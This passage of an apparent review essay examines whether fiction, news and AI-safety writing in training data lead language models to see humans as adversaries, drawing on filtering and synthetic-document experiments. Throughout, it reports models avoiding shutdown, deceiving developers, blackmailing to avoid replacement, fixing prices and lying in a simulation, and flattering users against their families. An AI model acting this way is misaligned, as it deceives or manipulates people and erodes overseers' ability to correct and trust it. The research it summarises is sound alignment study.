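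Sermanet and colleagues also had the model turn the stories into rules of conduct for robots. One rule, derived from *R.U.R.*, forbids a robot to start violence against humans "unless in immediate self-defense". Some of the rules leaned towards conflict, which the researchers found unsurprising because science fiction often revolves around "conflict between different groups or individuals". They did not count how often those groups were humans and machines. But the *R.U.R.* rule shows how the division between humans and machines can survive even when someone extracts only the good advice from a story, because a robot that follows the rule has to consider that humans might attack it.

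Fiction gives machines many other roles. In the hidden-word test by Liu and colleagues, RoBERTa predicted another machine word for a hidden "machine" only 25.8% of the time in science fiction and 30.2% in general fiction. For a hidden "human", it predicted a word from the same category more than half the time in both. When it replaced a machine with a supernatural being, its predictions in science fiction included gods, spirits, demons, angels and aliens, while those in general fiction were mostly titles for a god. It also predicted "sons" for the hidden word "machines" in a sentence from the 1935 novel *Land Under England*, which says that some people might as well have tried to marry a woman "to one of their machines".

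The neighbouring words of "machine" suggest both demons and sons, so the word has no settled role as an enemy. But the researchers searched only for "machine" and "machines", so they missed sentences that mention only robots, androids or named computers. Most conflict stories introduce their villains in such sentences.

### News and opinion

The newest study of tone in AI coverage is Piper and Pearman's *The Many Morals of AI* (2026). They searched twelve English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East for articles that mentioned AI between January 2022 and September 2024. The search returned 48,201 articles, including some about Air India rather than artificial intelligence. They used a language model to help narrow these to 8,924 that were really about AI, and kept 4,000 of the rejected articles for comparison. Two language models then labelled each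 article's tone and wrote a one-sentence moral, the lesson a reader would take away.

A North American article about AI had an estimated 33.1% chance of being negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in the other regions. But the chance was even higher for the North American comparison articles, at 40.8%, so North American newspapers seem to be negative about most topics and slightly less so about AI. Their AI articles were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, though controlling for tone removed two thirds of that gap.

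The morals are more informative than the tone. The words that set North American coverage apart were "skepticism", "risk", "exploitation", "greed" and "bias". Greed and exploitation are usually the acts of people and companies, so an article with that kind of moral is probably about a conflict between an AI company and the artists whose work it used, or between an employer and its staff. The coverage was most negative when it touched on politics, and was also negative about law, media and entertainment.

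Recent articles about AI are less favourable than older ones. Sanchis (2026), in *Perceptions of AI*, a report for the media-monitoring firm CARMA, evaluated 6,006 articles from 45 markets, published between January and June 2026. Of these, 47% were positive, down from 57% in 2025, and the negative share rose by 15 percentage points. The top four of the sixteen recurring narratives CARMA follows were AI as a productivity miracle, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner, and the arms race between countries. "AI is out of control" and "AI as an existential threat" are also among the sixteen, but neither made the top four. The most common specific objection to AI was job losses, at 13%, followed by monopoly power. CARMA wrote the report for public-relations staff, so its categories reflect risks to a company's reputation, but fear of a machine revolt would surely be one of those risks.

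Headlines are more neutral in tone than articles. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a preprint covering 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, classed 18.3% as positive and 5.1% as negative, which leaves about three quarters neutral. Some of that neutrality may come from analyzing only headlines, which have little room for tone.

A study by Fast and Horvitz of thirty years of AI coverage in *The New York Times*, cited in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hope for benefits such as better healthcare. But according to Corvinus University, an analysis of three American dailies from the year before generative AI took off found that superintelligence rarely came up. Journalists who mentioned it usually presented it as unrealistic or exaggerated.

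A model that learned about AI mainly from newspapers would therefore read about few rebellious machines. It might still read stories that set humans against machines, because an article's tone is a poor guide to whether it does this. A delighted report that an AI has beaten a team of human doctors does so, yet it would count as positive. An angry report about a company that used a faulty algorithm to cut people's benefits would count as negative, although the conflict is between people.

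### Training text

Novels have been part of training data since the first GPT model, which OpenAI trained on BookCorpus, a collection of about 7,000 novels. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, report that Google then trained its BERT model on the same collection and Wikipedia. They also cite the journalist Alex Reisner's finding that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction. To see what novels contribute, they compared a BERT model trained on Wikipedia alone with one trained on Wikipedia and the novels. They conclude that fiction matters most for a model's ability to invent plausible people.

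That may well help a chatbot have a character at all. We can learn little about machines from it, since BookCorpus covered popular genres such as romance and fantasy, in which nearly every speaking character is human or humanlike.

Tice and colleagues produced the 9.3% figure because they wanted to train a model on data with hardly any AI discourse. They wrote a blocklist of 685 terms in nine categories and used a program to search every document for them. Some terms were enough to flag a document by themselves. Others counted only when a document contained both a word for an intelligent entity and a negative term.

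| Category | Number of terms | Examples | When a document is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI terms | 151 | LLM, transformer | on any match |
| Fictional AI villains | 32 | HAL 9000, Skynet | on any match |
| AI safety organisations | 29 | MIRI, Redwood Research | on any match |
| AI companies | 9 | OpenAI, Anthropic | on any match |
| Intelligent entities | 128 | AI, robot, autonomous system | with any negative term below |
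| Negative verbs | 172 | kills, manipulates, deceives | with an intelligent entity |
| Negative adjectives | 112 | dangerous, misaligned, evil | with an intelligent entity |
| Negative nouns | 19 | goals, consciousness | with an intelligent entity |
| Extinction-risk terms | 33 | existential risk, extinction | with an intelligent entity |

The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, about 46.5 billion of 500 billion tokens, and 7.88% of the midtraining data. Models trained without the flagged text chose misaligned actions less often, so something in that text evidently made such actions more likely.

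But the figure is far too broad to measure conflict stories. It includes any document that names OpenAI, even a report on the company's new office. The two halves of a pair can be anywhere in a document, so the search would flag a review of a robot lawnmower that called the blades dangerous. "Goals" counts as a negative noun, so a school's page about its robot football team would also match. "Transformer" is the design behind most language models, but the word also refers to a piece of electrical equipment. Most of the flagged documents came from the paired search, but technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks" dominated the list of the most common keywords.

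Tice and colleagues accepted these false alarms on purpose. They had labelled 529 documents by hand, and 230 of them either discussed misaligned AI or showed intelligent non-human beings in conflict with humans. They then adjusted the blocklist until it caught all 230 while flagging less than a tenth of the training data, so the 9.3% result is partly due to that limit. The 230 documents don't give a rate either, because the researchers looked for science fiction terms and AI safety writing when choosing what to label.

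The flagged material is mixed, as the reproduced documents show. One is a news item about a public meeting on military AI at Carnegie Mellon University, where one speaker hoped that AI would reduce civilian casualties. Another is a podcast transcript that consists mainly of the host advertising his free networking course. In the last few lines, his guest says that if there were another species as intelligent as humans, the two would be in "genocidal conflict" until one side lost. The document ends with a comprehension question about the name of the networking course.

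That transcript states the us-versus-them view as purely as anything in *The Matrix*, but in only two sentences. The whole page would count as a conflict story in a tally of documents, even though those sentences would add very little to a tally of tokens.

Even if only one flagged token in a hundred came from a conflict story, conflict stories would account for 465 million tokens, or about 3,500 novels of ordinary length. The one-in-a-hundred share is an assumption, and the true share could be several times higher or lower.

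Counting names and phrases such as "Skynet" or "robot uprising" in an open collection of training text would narrow this down only slightly, because people write "Skynet" when they review the film, argue about military drones or joke about their vacuum cleaners. A more useful count would sort documents by how they present humans, for instance as a machine's friends, owners, oppressors or rivals. The labels on the 230 documents come close to this, but they group technical essays about AI safety with stories of war between species.

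### Why frequency is not influence

Even an exact count would not show how much a model learns from these stories, because a few of them account for a large part of what people write about fictional machines. When the British survey asked respondents to explain AI to a friend, 14 mentioned fiction. The works they named were all films or television series, and Cave and colleagues list only five titles. *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, about a robot boy who wants his human mother to love him, got six mentions, probably partly because of its title, and *The Terminator* got two. The researchers point out that 14 people are too few to prove anything. But if writing on the web is similarly concentrated, a model's training text will contain the outline of *The Terminator* thousands of times and the plot of most robot novels hardly ever.

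Developers usually remove duplicate pages before training, but this removes far fewer retellings than exact copies. If a thousand fans each summarise *The Terminator* in their own words, they produce a thousand different documents. Retellings may also teach a model more than copies would, since the model in the Pangolin experiment learned to answer in German from many rewordings of one statement.

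Conflict stories could be a tiny part of all text about AI and still be a large part of the text in which a machine talks about humans in its own voice. Nearly all text that mentions an AI describes it as a product, a research topic or an investment, and doesn't show what the AI thinks of people. A model that has to write an AI's opinion of humanity has few examples to draw on besides conflict stories, friendlier fiction and, more recently, published chatbot conversations. None of the figures for fiction, news or training text measures conflict stories as a share of the text in which machines talk about humans.

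The timing of text about misbehaving AIs in training can matter more than its quantity. Tice and colleagues used language models to generate documents about such AIs. They trained one model on these documents throughout pretraining and midtraining, for a total of 5.5 billion tokens. Other models got them only in midtraining or in a short extra stage of 1 billion tokens after it. All the models then went through the same post-training. When told that it was an AI assistant, the model trained on the most text about misbehaving AIs chose the misaligned action 19% of the time, compared with 41% to 43% for the models that got it late and 39% for a model with no added documents.

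The model that saw the most of these documents therefore behaved better. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad conduct easier for post-training to correct. Adding the documents late seems powerful mainly by comparison, because the resulting rates were only slightly above that of the model with no added documents, a difference about the size of the measurement error. Documents about well-behaved AIs worked best when included throughout training, lowering the rate to 10%. Including them only in the short extra stage achieved most of that reduction, lowering the rate to 14% with less than a fifth of the text. A modest collection of robot stories added near the end of training could therefore affect a model more than many times as much text scattered through the earlier web pages, while barely changing a count of the whole corpus.

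## Theories of why a model might or might not adopt the stories' view

A language model can describe Skynet accurately without taking Skynet's side. Conflict stories affect how a chatbot regards humans only if the model draws on them when it writes the chatbot's own lines. Some theories explain why it would. Others suggest that it would copy people instead, or that a system could resist its makers without copying anyone.

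### Playing a part without choosing one

Researchers had been describing chatbots as characters for about a year before *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) worked out the idea in detail. A chatbot continues a script, which begins with a description of the Assistant that the user never sees. Each reply adds to the script, so the character can change during a conversation, and a user can lead a chatbot into a role its developers never intended. Because the love triangle is a familiar plot, a chatbot given the right prompts will start to talk like a rejected lover. The AI that attacks humans to protect itself is also a familiar character, and Shanahan and his co-authors warned that life might imitate art "quite literally".

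A model does not settle on a character in advance, which Shanahan and colleagues compare to a game of twenty questions. A person who has to think of an object picks one at the start, but a chatbot only keeps each answer consistent with the earlier ones. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits, and if she has it generate that answer again, it may name a different one. Many characters likewise fit a conversation at any moment, and each new line rules some of them out. A chatbot could therefore be pleasant for an hour without ruling out an assistant who secretly resents the work, because a contented assistant and a resentful one would have said the same things.

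Most characters who say "I" in the training text are human, so Shanahan and his co-authors, like Schoen, think a model can pick up self-preservation from people, not only from fictional machines. That is how they explain a remark by Microsoft's Bing chatbot about putting its own survival first. They expect a model to stop playing humans if its prompt presents it as a language model and its training text explains what that means. It is less clear whether a language-model character would try to save the servers, the program running on them, or just the one conversation. They were writing mainly about base models, and said it was unclear how well the idea of role play describes a model after post-training.

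### A part that nobody had written

In *the void*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2025) argues that the Assistant was a badly underwritten character from the start. When researchers first asked base models to play a helpful, honest and harmless AI, no such AI existed, so the training text contained no record of one. It did contain fictional robots, but few whose main job was answering typed questions. The developers had described how the character should behave but little else about it. Telling the model that it was an AI did not help much, because it then had to predict what an AI like itself would say, and the text left that open.

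Newer models can learn from plenty of text about earlier chatbots, including complaints, jokes, and many predictions that their successors will deceive people. According to nostalgebraist, people who write about how AI assistants will go wrong are helping to define the character that later models play. Post-training might not correct this, since a sincere assistant and one that is biding its time could give the same answers to every training question. The text about chatbots might then determine which of the two the model becomes.

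Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that he agreed with basically all of the essay except the idea that talking about future alignment problems has a substantial effect. Without that effect, the essay explains why the Assistant is vague but not why it would turn against anyone. Another participant proposed writing the Assistant as someone who deserves respect and a limited amount of trust, then treating it that way and expecting the same in return.

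### The arithmetic of choosing a character

Marks and colleagues state the idea in terms of probability. Pretraining gives a model a range of possible characters, some of them likelier than others. Each post-training example then serves as evidence about the Assistant, so characters who would have given the approved answer gain weight and the rest lose it. The conversation itself supplies more evidence of the same kind. The rule for combining these is Bayes' theorem:

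P(character | text) ∝ P(text | character) × P(character)

The last term is the prior, the probability of the character before the model took in the text. The middle term is the probability of the text if that character were speaking. Multiplying the two gives each character a score, and dividing each score by the sum of all the scores turns it into a probability.

Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that a model assigns a prior of 5% to "hostile machine" and 95% to "ordinary assistant". A user then mentions that engineers will shut the system down tonight, a remark ten times as likely in stories about hostile machines as in text about ordinary assistants. Multiplying each prior by its relative likelihood gives 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 for the hostile machine and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for the ordinary assistant. The probability of the hostile machine therefore rises to 0.5 ÷ 1.45, or about 34%. If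 post-training had first cut its prior to 0.5%, the same remark would raise it only to about 5%.

A second cue of the same strength, such as an email showing that the engineers lied, would raise that 5% back to about 33% if the two cues are independent. On these numbers, post-training protects against one cue but not two. This would explain how a chatbot could behave well in millions of ordinary chats but like a film villain in a test full of dramatic details. However, nobody has measured these quantities in a real chatbot, and a theory with adjustable priors can fit almost any result after the fact.

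Adding a third character shows why resistance to shutdown is poor evidence of hostility. Suppose the model starts with an 85% chance of speaking as the ordinary assistant, 10% as a frightened human and 5% as the hostile machine. Suppose also that a threat to the speaker's existence is ten times as likely to appear in text about either of the last two as in text about the assistant. After such a threat, the probabilities become 36%, 43% and 21%. The model now has a 64% chance of speaking as a character who wants to survive, but only a third of that comes from the one who regards humans as the other side. A test that recorded only whether the model resisted shutdown could not distinguish the hostile machine from the frightened human.

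Marks and his co-authors think fictional AIs partly shape the Assistant. They call the Terminator and HAL 9000 bad role models, and report that assistants early in post-training sometimes say they want to take over the world and make as many paperclips as possible. Researchers examining a model's internal activity also found that patterns associated with chatbots, such as Amazon's Alexa and computer-controlled characters in video games, are commonly active when the model writes the Assistant's lines. So the model draws on machines as well as people, but Alexa is not in conflict with humans, and a video game character need not be either. Fiction also offers few examples of some traits that developers want, such as being comfortable with being switched off, so the model has little to copy when shutdown comes up.

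A model might also adopt the stories' view from their plots. Marks and his co-authors suggest that a model may continue a story in which the Assistant is sincerely helpful until something corrupts it, as happens to the chemistry teacher in *Breaking Bad*. The Assistant's character would show no sign of this beforehand. *R.U.R.* has a similar plot, in which an early scene shows an obedient robot typist and the robots later massacre humans. A model could learn from the play that peace between humans and robots doesn't last, even if it never learned to write a robot who hates people.

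### Why the human point of view might win

Humans wrote nearly all of the training text, and when they say "we" about a very large group they usually mean humans, as in a history of medicine about how we learned to wash our hands or a sermon about why we are here. Claude's remark about "our ancestors" follows this habit. Marks and his co-authors describe a stronger case, in which a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. A speaker that thinks it has a human body is unlikely to think of humans as "them". The habit may be weakest in conversations about AI, where the contrast between humans and machines is part of the subject.

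Conflict stories are also mostly told from the human side. A model that continues *The Terminator* mostly predicts what frightened people say and do, and Skynet has no lines to imitate. This is a good reason to doubt that a model would adopt the machines' view of humans from stories where the machines are silent. It is a weaker reason for Radius in *R.U.R.* or Agent Smith in *The Matrix*, because a model has to learn how they talk about humans to predict their speeches. It is weaker still for liberation stories, which often follow the machine throughout.

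A third objection is that models can tell fiction from fact. They need to do this to predict text, because what follows "the robot raised its gun" in a novel differs from what follows it in a police report. Models can be very sensitive to such context. When Marks and his co-authors gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation formatting, it continued them as if they came from a programmer's notebook file, including the technical details that normally appear at the end of one, instead of writing a poem. A model this sensitive to context could learn how HAL behaves without adopting that behaviour. But an invented conversation about a secret shutdown may look more like a film scene than office email, so the model may respond as a film's AI would. Recognising fiction also doesn't protect a model from the influence of essays and news reports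 that present conflict between humans and machines as fact.

### Where the Assistant sits among 275 roles

The Assistant may also resemble people in helpful jobs much more than film robots. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *The Assistant Axis*, using three openly available models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They had each model answer the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from gamer to oracle to hive, under five differently worded instructions per role. They recorded the numbers inside the network as it wrote, then averaged them for each role and for the model's ordinary Assistant replies. Two roles count as similar if their averages point in similar directions.

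They then looked for the dimension along which the roles differed most, which was nearly the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and characters such as a bard, a ghost and a leviathan were at the other. The ordinary Assistant was almost as far towards the professional end as any role. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are 0 and 1, it was 0.03 from the nearer end, compared with at least 0.27 on each of the next nine dimensions. The roles most like it included the generalist, the interpreter and the synthesizer.

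The researchers also examined base models to see whether this dimension existed before post-training. They added the direction that runs towards the Assistant to the internal numbers of two base models, then had the models complete sentences such as "My job is to". The models wrote more often about supportive and professional work, such as that of therapists and consultants, and less often about a religious or spiritual purpose. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters and becomes an AI later, in post-training. This is the best evidence for the professional theory, though the test is somewhat biased towards it, because "My job is to" is a more likely opening for a human with a job than for a film robot.

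The robot persona seems somewhat cold in the study. On Qwen's third dimension, "robot" is at the same end as the hacker, spy, saboteur and smuggler, opposite the caregiver and the healer. In Llama, its neighbours are the mathematician, the virus, the examiner and the void. The ordinary Assistant is near the middle of these dimensions, so it shares at most part of the robot's coldness. The researchers are unsure how to label the dimensions, and Gemma's third dimension has an entirely different meaning.

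A model that stops playing the Assistant might act like a rebellious machine instead. Lu and her co-authors tested this indirectly by changing models' internal numbers to move them away from the Assistant character, then asking questions such as "What is your name?" Qwen, told to act as a debugger, said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience. Told to act as an economist, it said it was born in São Paulo. Gemma more often gave nonhuman names, and Llama gave human and nonhuman names equally often. When pushed further, Llama and Gemma became theatrical and mystical. The researchers do not describe a rebellious machine among these characters, but they sorted the answers only into human, nonhuman and mystical, so a hostile machine would not have had its own category.

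Conversations can move a model in the same direction without anyone altering its internals. The researchers had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. Coding and writing kept the target models close to the Assistant, while therapy-like conversations and discussions of whether AIs are self-aware moved them away from it. A model is therefore least reliably close to a consultant when someone presses it about what it is, which is also when stories about AIs would seem most relevant.

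The persona that replaced the Assistant in these cases was clingy and flattering. Qwen called a simulated user a pioneer of "the new kind of mind" and told her that her worried relative "can't see what you see". In another conversation it promised to be with the user forever. The first conversation does divide people into two groups, but it puts the user and the AI together against her family, which resembles an unhealthy romance more than the conflict between humans and machines in *The Matrix*. A model's distance from the Assistant is also a poor guide to which persona has replaced it. Angel and demon personas are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

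None of the three models was among the strongest of its time, and none reasoned at length before answering. The study also measured personality and occupation more than loyalty. One question was how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work. The answer would distinguish a diplomat from a grump, but it wouldn't show whether the speaker sides with humans or machines.

### Resisting shutdown without a story

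An early explanation of why an AI might fight its makers does not depend on fiction. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a robot built to play chess would resist being switched off, because it cannot win games while it is off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the term instrumental convergence for the general idea that the same steps are useful for very different goals. These steps include staying in operation, acquiring resources and preventing anyone from changing the goal. A system that is competent enough would have a reason to take them in pursuit of almost any goal.

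Programs can learn to pursue a goal without copying a character. Marks and his co-authors point to systems that learned superhuman chess and Go by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to success. The systems started from random settings and used no human games, so they had no characters to copy. But they don't resist shutdown, because nothing in a game of chess gives them information about an off switch. The argument applies only to a system that understands its own situation and can act on that understanding, as chatbots with access to email and company files increasingly can.

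Misconduct in pursuit of a goal is hard to assign to one theory. In a simulation where Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit, it colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. The profit goal would be enough to explain the price fixing, because fixing prices raises profits. But the model might also have been playing one of the many businesspeople in its training text who fix prices, and neither explanation requires a story about robots.

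Marks and his co-authors argue that by the end of pretraining a model can already simulate many kinds of people pursuing many kinds of aims. They expect later training to adapt one of these characters, because that is simpler than building a goal-seeking system from nothing. They compare this to the way evolution turned the same forelimb bones into different limbs. They concede that the argument may weaken as companies do more post-training, and they are unsure whether the Assistant's character explains all of the model's behaviour even now. Some researchers picture the model as a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own aims that wears the Assistant as a mask. Others think it is closer to a neutral program that runs the Assistant as a simulation.

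One experiment counts against the strictest form of the neutral view. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a probability puzzle (heads) and a plan to poison a city's water (tails), and stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Its base model typically had no preference in such tests, so post-training had changed what the model predicted even when the Assistant wasn't speaking. The Assistant's preferences may have influenced how the model wrote the user's words, or the model may have acquired preferences of its own. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

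### What each theory predicts

The theories are easiest to tell apart by what should happen when researchers change one thing and leave the rest alone.

| Main source of the conduct | Changing only the text about AIs | Facing shutdown | Regarding humans as a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional and predicted AIs | Changes conduct, most of all when the model speaks as an AI | Resists more when the scene resembles a story, and may talk of freedom or humanity | Sides with machines if the stories do |
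| Human characters | Changes little | Pleads, bargains or accepts it, as a person might | Says "we" and means humans |
| Goals learned in training | Changes little | Resists when shutdown would prevent the goal, and stops when it wouldn't | Treats humans and AIs alike, as help or as obstacles |

Persona selection spans the first two rows, since it allows the Assistant to draw on both humans and machines. Marks and his co-authors expect dangerous conduct to come from familiar traits like ambition, paranoia or resentment. If a model did harm in a way no person or fictional character ever would, that would be evidence against the theory. It is less clear which characters should influence the Assistant most. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that stories containing no AIs can change the Assistant, which may conflict with the theory.

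These explanations can also be true together. A model might resist shutdown because it has a goal to pursue, but talk about shutdown in language it learned from a film. Filtering the film out of the training data would then change what the model says without stopping the resistance. An experiment that measured only what the model said would overestimate the stories' influence.

The most useful test of the us-versus-them question would keep the threat the same and vary whether a human or an AI makes it. A system pursuing only its task should resist an AI supervisor as hard as a human one. A model playing a frightened person also has no obvious reason to treat the two differently, unless the character trusts the human more. If a model yielded to the AI but resisted the human, with the same task and the same consequences, neither theory would explain the difference well, and the most likely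 source would be the machines in conflict stories.

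## Experiments that change what a model reads about AI

The most direct way to test whether AI discourse changes a model is to train copies that differ only in their training text about AI, then compare their behavior. Two research groups have tried this with the same collection of synthetic documents, which are texts that language models generate for use as training data. Tice and colleagues trained small models from scratch and found large effects. OpenAI then gave some of the documents to a larger model and trained it to reason. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports that the effects persisted on questions resembling the documents but mostly disappeared on others.

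### Four models with different reading

Tice and colleagues compared four versions of their model, which has 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The first was trained on 500 billion tokens of ordinary web text before midtraining. The second was trained on the same amount, but the researchers removed the text flagged by the blocklist and repeated other documents to fill the gap. The third and fourth were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents about an AI in a high-stakes situation, which made up about 1% of the total. In the third version's documents, the AI misbehaves, for example by deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown, while in the fourth's it does what its developers would want.

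Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the 4,174 test questions, drawing on blog posts, essays, podcast transcripts and a textbook about AI safety. Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts and 1,503 from the textbook. One source was *AI 2027*, in which a fictional AI works out how to make its successor loyal to itself. Claude turned that passage into the question about a secretly loyal successor, which begins, "You are tasked with designing the architecture and training process for your successor model."

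For each article question, other language models wrote about 2,800 bad examples and about as many good ones, as research papers, news stories, lectures, science fiction passages and film summaries. One good example, which OpenAI reproduces, is a film treatment about an AI in a data centre that reviews another AI's code and chooses to be honest. One bad example is a news feature about an AI monitor that notices a security flaw and keeps quiet. No documents were written for the textbook questions, so those questions show whether a model learned anything beyond the situations it had read about.

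The researchers told each model that it was an AI and recorded which of the two actions it chose. They asked every question in eight formats, with the answers in both orders, because small models often favour an option because of its position. The table gives the share of misaligned choices, including for the versions given the synthetic documents late in training. The models in the last column had been through post-training and were given the instruction "You are an AI assistant."

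| What the model read about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 41% |
| Web text with AI discourse filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Bad examples in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 47% |
| Bad examples in the short extra stage only | 74% | 68% | 48% |
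| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 12% |
| Good examples in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 20% |
| Good examples in the short extra stage only | 1% | 1% | 14% |

The good examples had the clearest effect, cutting misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on the article questions and from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions that nobody had written documents for. Filtering also reduced misaligned choices, but by less, so something in ordinary AI discourse makes a small model more likely to pick the bad option. Ignorance alone doesn't explain the filtered model's 31%, because a model that had no idea what an AI would do would guess, and pick the bad option half the time.

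Adding bad examples throughout training raised the rate of misaligned choices by six percentage points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions. The rate had plenty of room to rise, since models given the bad examples late in training chose the misaligned action 67% to 74% of the time on the article questions. This is evidence against the explanation that ordinary web text already contains so many bad AIs that more of them make no difference.

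### Why the late documents look so powerful

A model that had just read 500 million tokens of bad examples was much worse than one that had read ten times as many over the whole of its training. Good examples also had a larger effect when the model read them late, bringing the rate down to 1%. Post-training then added about 4 billion tokens of other text, after which the rate fell from 74% to 48% for the model that had read bad examples late and rose from 1% to 14% for the one that had read good examples late. The figures from before post-training probably partly reflect how recently the model had seen similar choices, so the last column is the better guide to what lasts.

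On the article questions too, the model trained on bad examples throughout ended up making fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on none (27% against 41%). Post-training may not account for all of the first model's improvement, because its misaligned choices had already fallen substantially during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though the share of bad examples in its training data had not changed. The researchers could not explain this earlier fall.

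Post-training also made some models worse. Its safety examples dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for toxic or dangerous material, rather than deception or power seeking, and the researchers think this is why the well-behaved models got worse. The post-training was weak in other ways too. Olmo 3, an open model of similar size whose post-training recipe they largely copied, chose the misaligned action 14% of the time under the same instruction without having read any of their documents. The good examples in those documents therefore brought a poorly behaved model to about the same level as a better-trained model that hadn't read them.

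The results depend heavily on the details of training, as an earlier draft that Tice and colleagues posted online for comment shows. In that draft, the bad examples appeared only in midtraining and raised the rate of misaligned choices on article questions from 41% to 61%. The draft also claimed that a little further training on harmless material, such as Python exercises, would undo post-training and bring the misaligned choices back. When the researchers repeated this with far more data, the effect disappeared, and they wrote that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves". In the final version, the models given further training kept roughly the rates they had at the end of post-training.

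Each training run cost about $35,000, so the researchers trained each version only once. Their error bars show how much the answers vary with the wording of the prompt, but not how much they would vary if the same model were trained again. Random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the drop from 45% to 9%, but it could explain the six-point rise from bad examples.

Good examples did not protect a model against bad training later. The researchers further trained all four main versions on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, which is known to make models misbehave on unrelated subjects too. All four then misbehaved in this way, and none was consistently more resistant than the others.

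### Stories about good AIs did little

Tice and colleagues also tried teaching good conduct through longer fiction. One collection contained 5,219 texts (881 million tokens) based on old novels, with a friendly AI written into them. In one text, Huckleberry Finn has a happy and steadfast AI companion. A second collection contained 28,872 stories about a virtuous being with an invented name who followed a list of principles. The researchers used both collections in midtraining, and both worked much less well than the short documents about high-stakes choices. The invented name helped somewhat when the researchers told the model that it was that being.

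Much of a novel is about scenery, plot and other characters, so a model reads relatively little about the AI. The researchers also suggest that a 6.9-billion-parameter model may be unable to generalize from reading about kindness on a raft to being honest about a successor's design. A commenter on the draft by Tice and colleagues suggested that the short documents worked well largely because they resembled the test questions.

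The test may also have missed what a model learned from the novels. The two-choice questions are mostly about conduct such as sandbagging or seizing computing power. A story in which an AI is Huck's loyal friend contains almost nothing about such conduct, but a good deal about how an AI might regard a human. A model could have learned a warmer view of people from the novels and still have scored badly.

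The experiment provides little evidence about whether frightening fiction does harm. The bad examples included science fiction passages and film summaries, but the researchers did not test these separately from the research papers and news stories, so it is unclear whether fiction has more effect than the same amount of safety research.

### Filtering out bad AIs or adding good ones

On these results, adding good examples is much more effective than filtering out bad ones, and it works nearly as well on unfiltered text as on filtered text. On article questions, the model that read good examples with unfiltered text had a rate of 9% before post-training and 12% after it, compared with 4% and 11% for the model that read them with filtered text.

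Tice and colleagues think this is because many of the good examples show an AI that considers the misaligned action, sees why it would be useful, and decides against it. The filtered model's training data included almost nothing about an AI in that position, since filtering can remove bad examples without adding good ones. The model's answers to a personality questionnaire were also closer to chance, apparently because it had learned little about what an AI system is like.

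The comparison isn't quite fair to filtering, though, because the researchers wrote the good examples with the test's situations in mind, while their blocklist was crude. A more careful filter might do better, or it might do worse if the crude one helped by removing something other than the villains. The researchers still see a case for filtering some kinds of text, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching.

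With good examples added, average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points, although the researchers could not say how much of that was ordinary variation between runs.

*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a different objection. It argues that a model skilled at judging where text comes from could recognise the good examples as fabricated, since nothing else in its training text refers to them. The model might then develop a paranoid character that deeply mistrusts its creators. This is one of the few arguments in the debate that address a model's attitude to humans, though only to the humans who train it.

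One reply to *Alignment pretraining could backfire* is that developers could avoid deceiving the model by stating openly that the stories are synthetic and explaining what they are for. The reply cites a 2025 experiment by Slocum and colleagues, in which the apparent reliability of a document's source made little difference to how well such training worked. That is reassuring about current models, but the objection is about more perceptive ones, and even according to the reply, future models might differ.

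### OpenAI's test on a larger model

OpenAI started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. It trained one copy on 230,000 of the good examples from Tice and colleagues (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of bad examples, and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training on mathematics, coding and other problems whose answers a program can check. The researchers left out safety training because it could have hidden or exaggerated the effect of the documents. The three copies ended up about equally capable.

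On the original two-choice questions, the copy that had read good examples behaved best, the one that had read bad examples behaved worst, and the third was in between, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three copies chose the aligned action far more often than the small models had.

The researchers then tested the copies in conversation with seven tests, most of which resembled the documents less. The tests covered several behaviors, including compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models, willingness to remove safety checks, and deception in situations drawn from real ChatGPT conversations. On five of the seven, it made little difference whether a copy had read good or bad examples.

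Blackmail was one of the two exceptions. In this scenario, the model learns that it will be replaced and can blackmail a human to prevent it. The copy trained on good examples behaved better than the one trained on bad examples, as the self-fulfilling hypothesis predicts. The scenario also resembles the training documents, since an AI under threat has to choose between an honest and a dishonest course. But the copy trained on bad examples did no worse than the copy trained on neither, so the documents about misbehaving AIs evidently did not cause the blackmail, though the good ones may have helped to prevent it.

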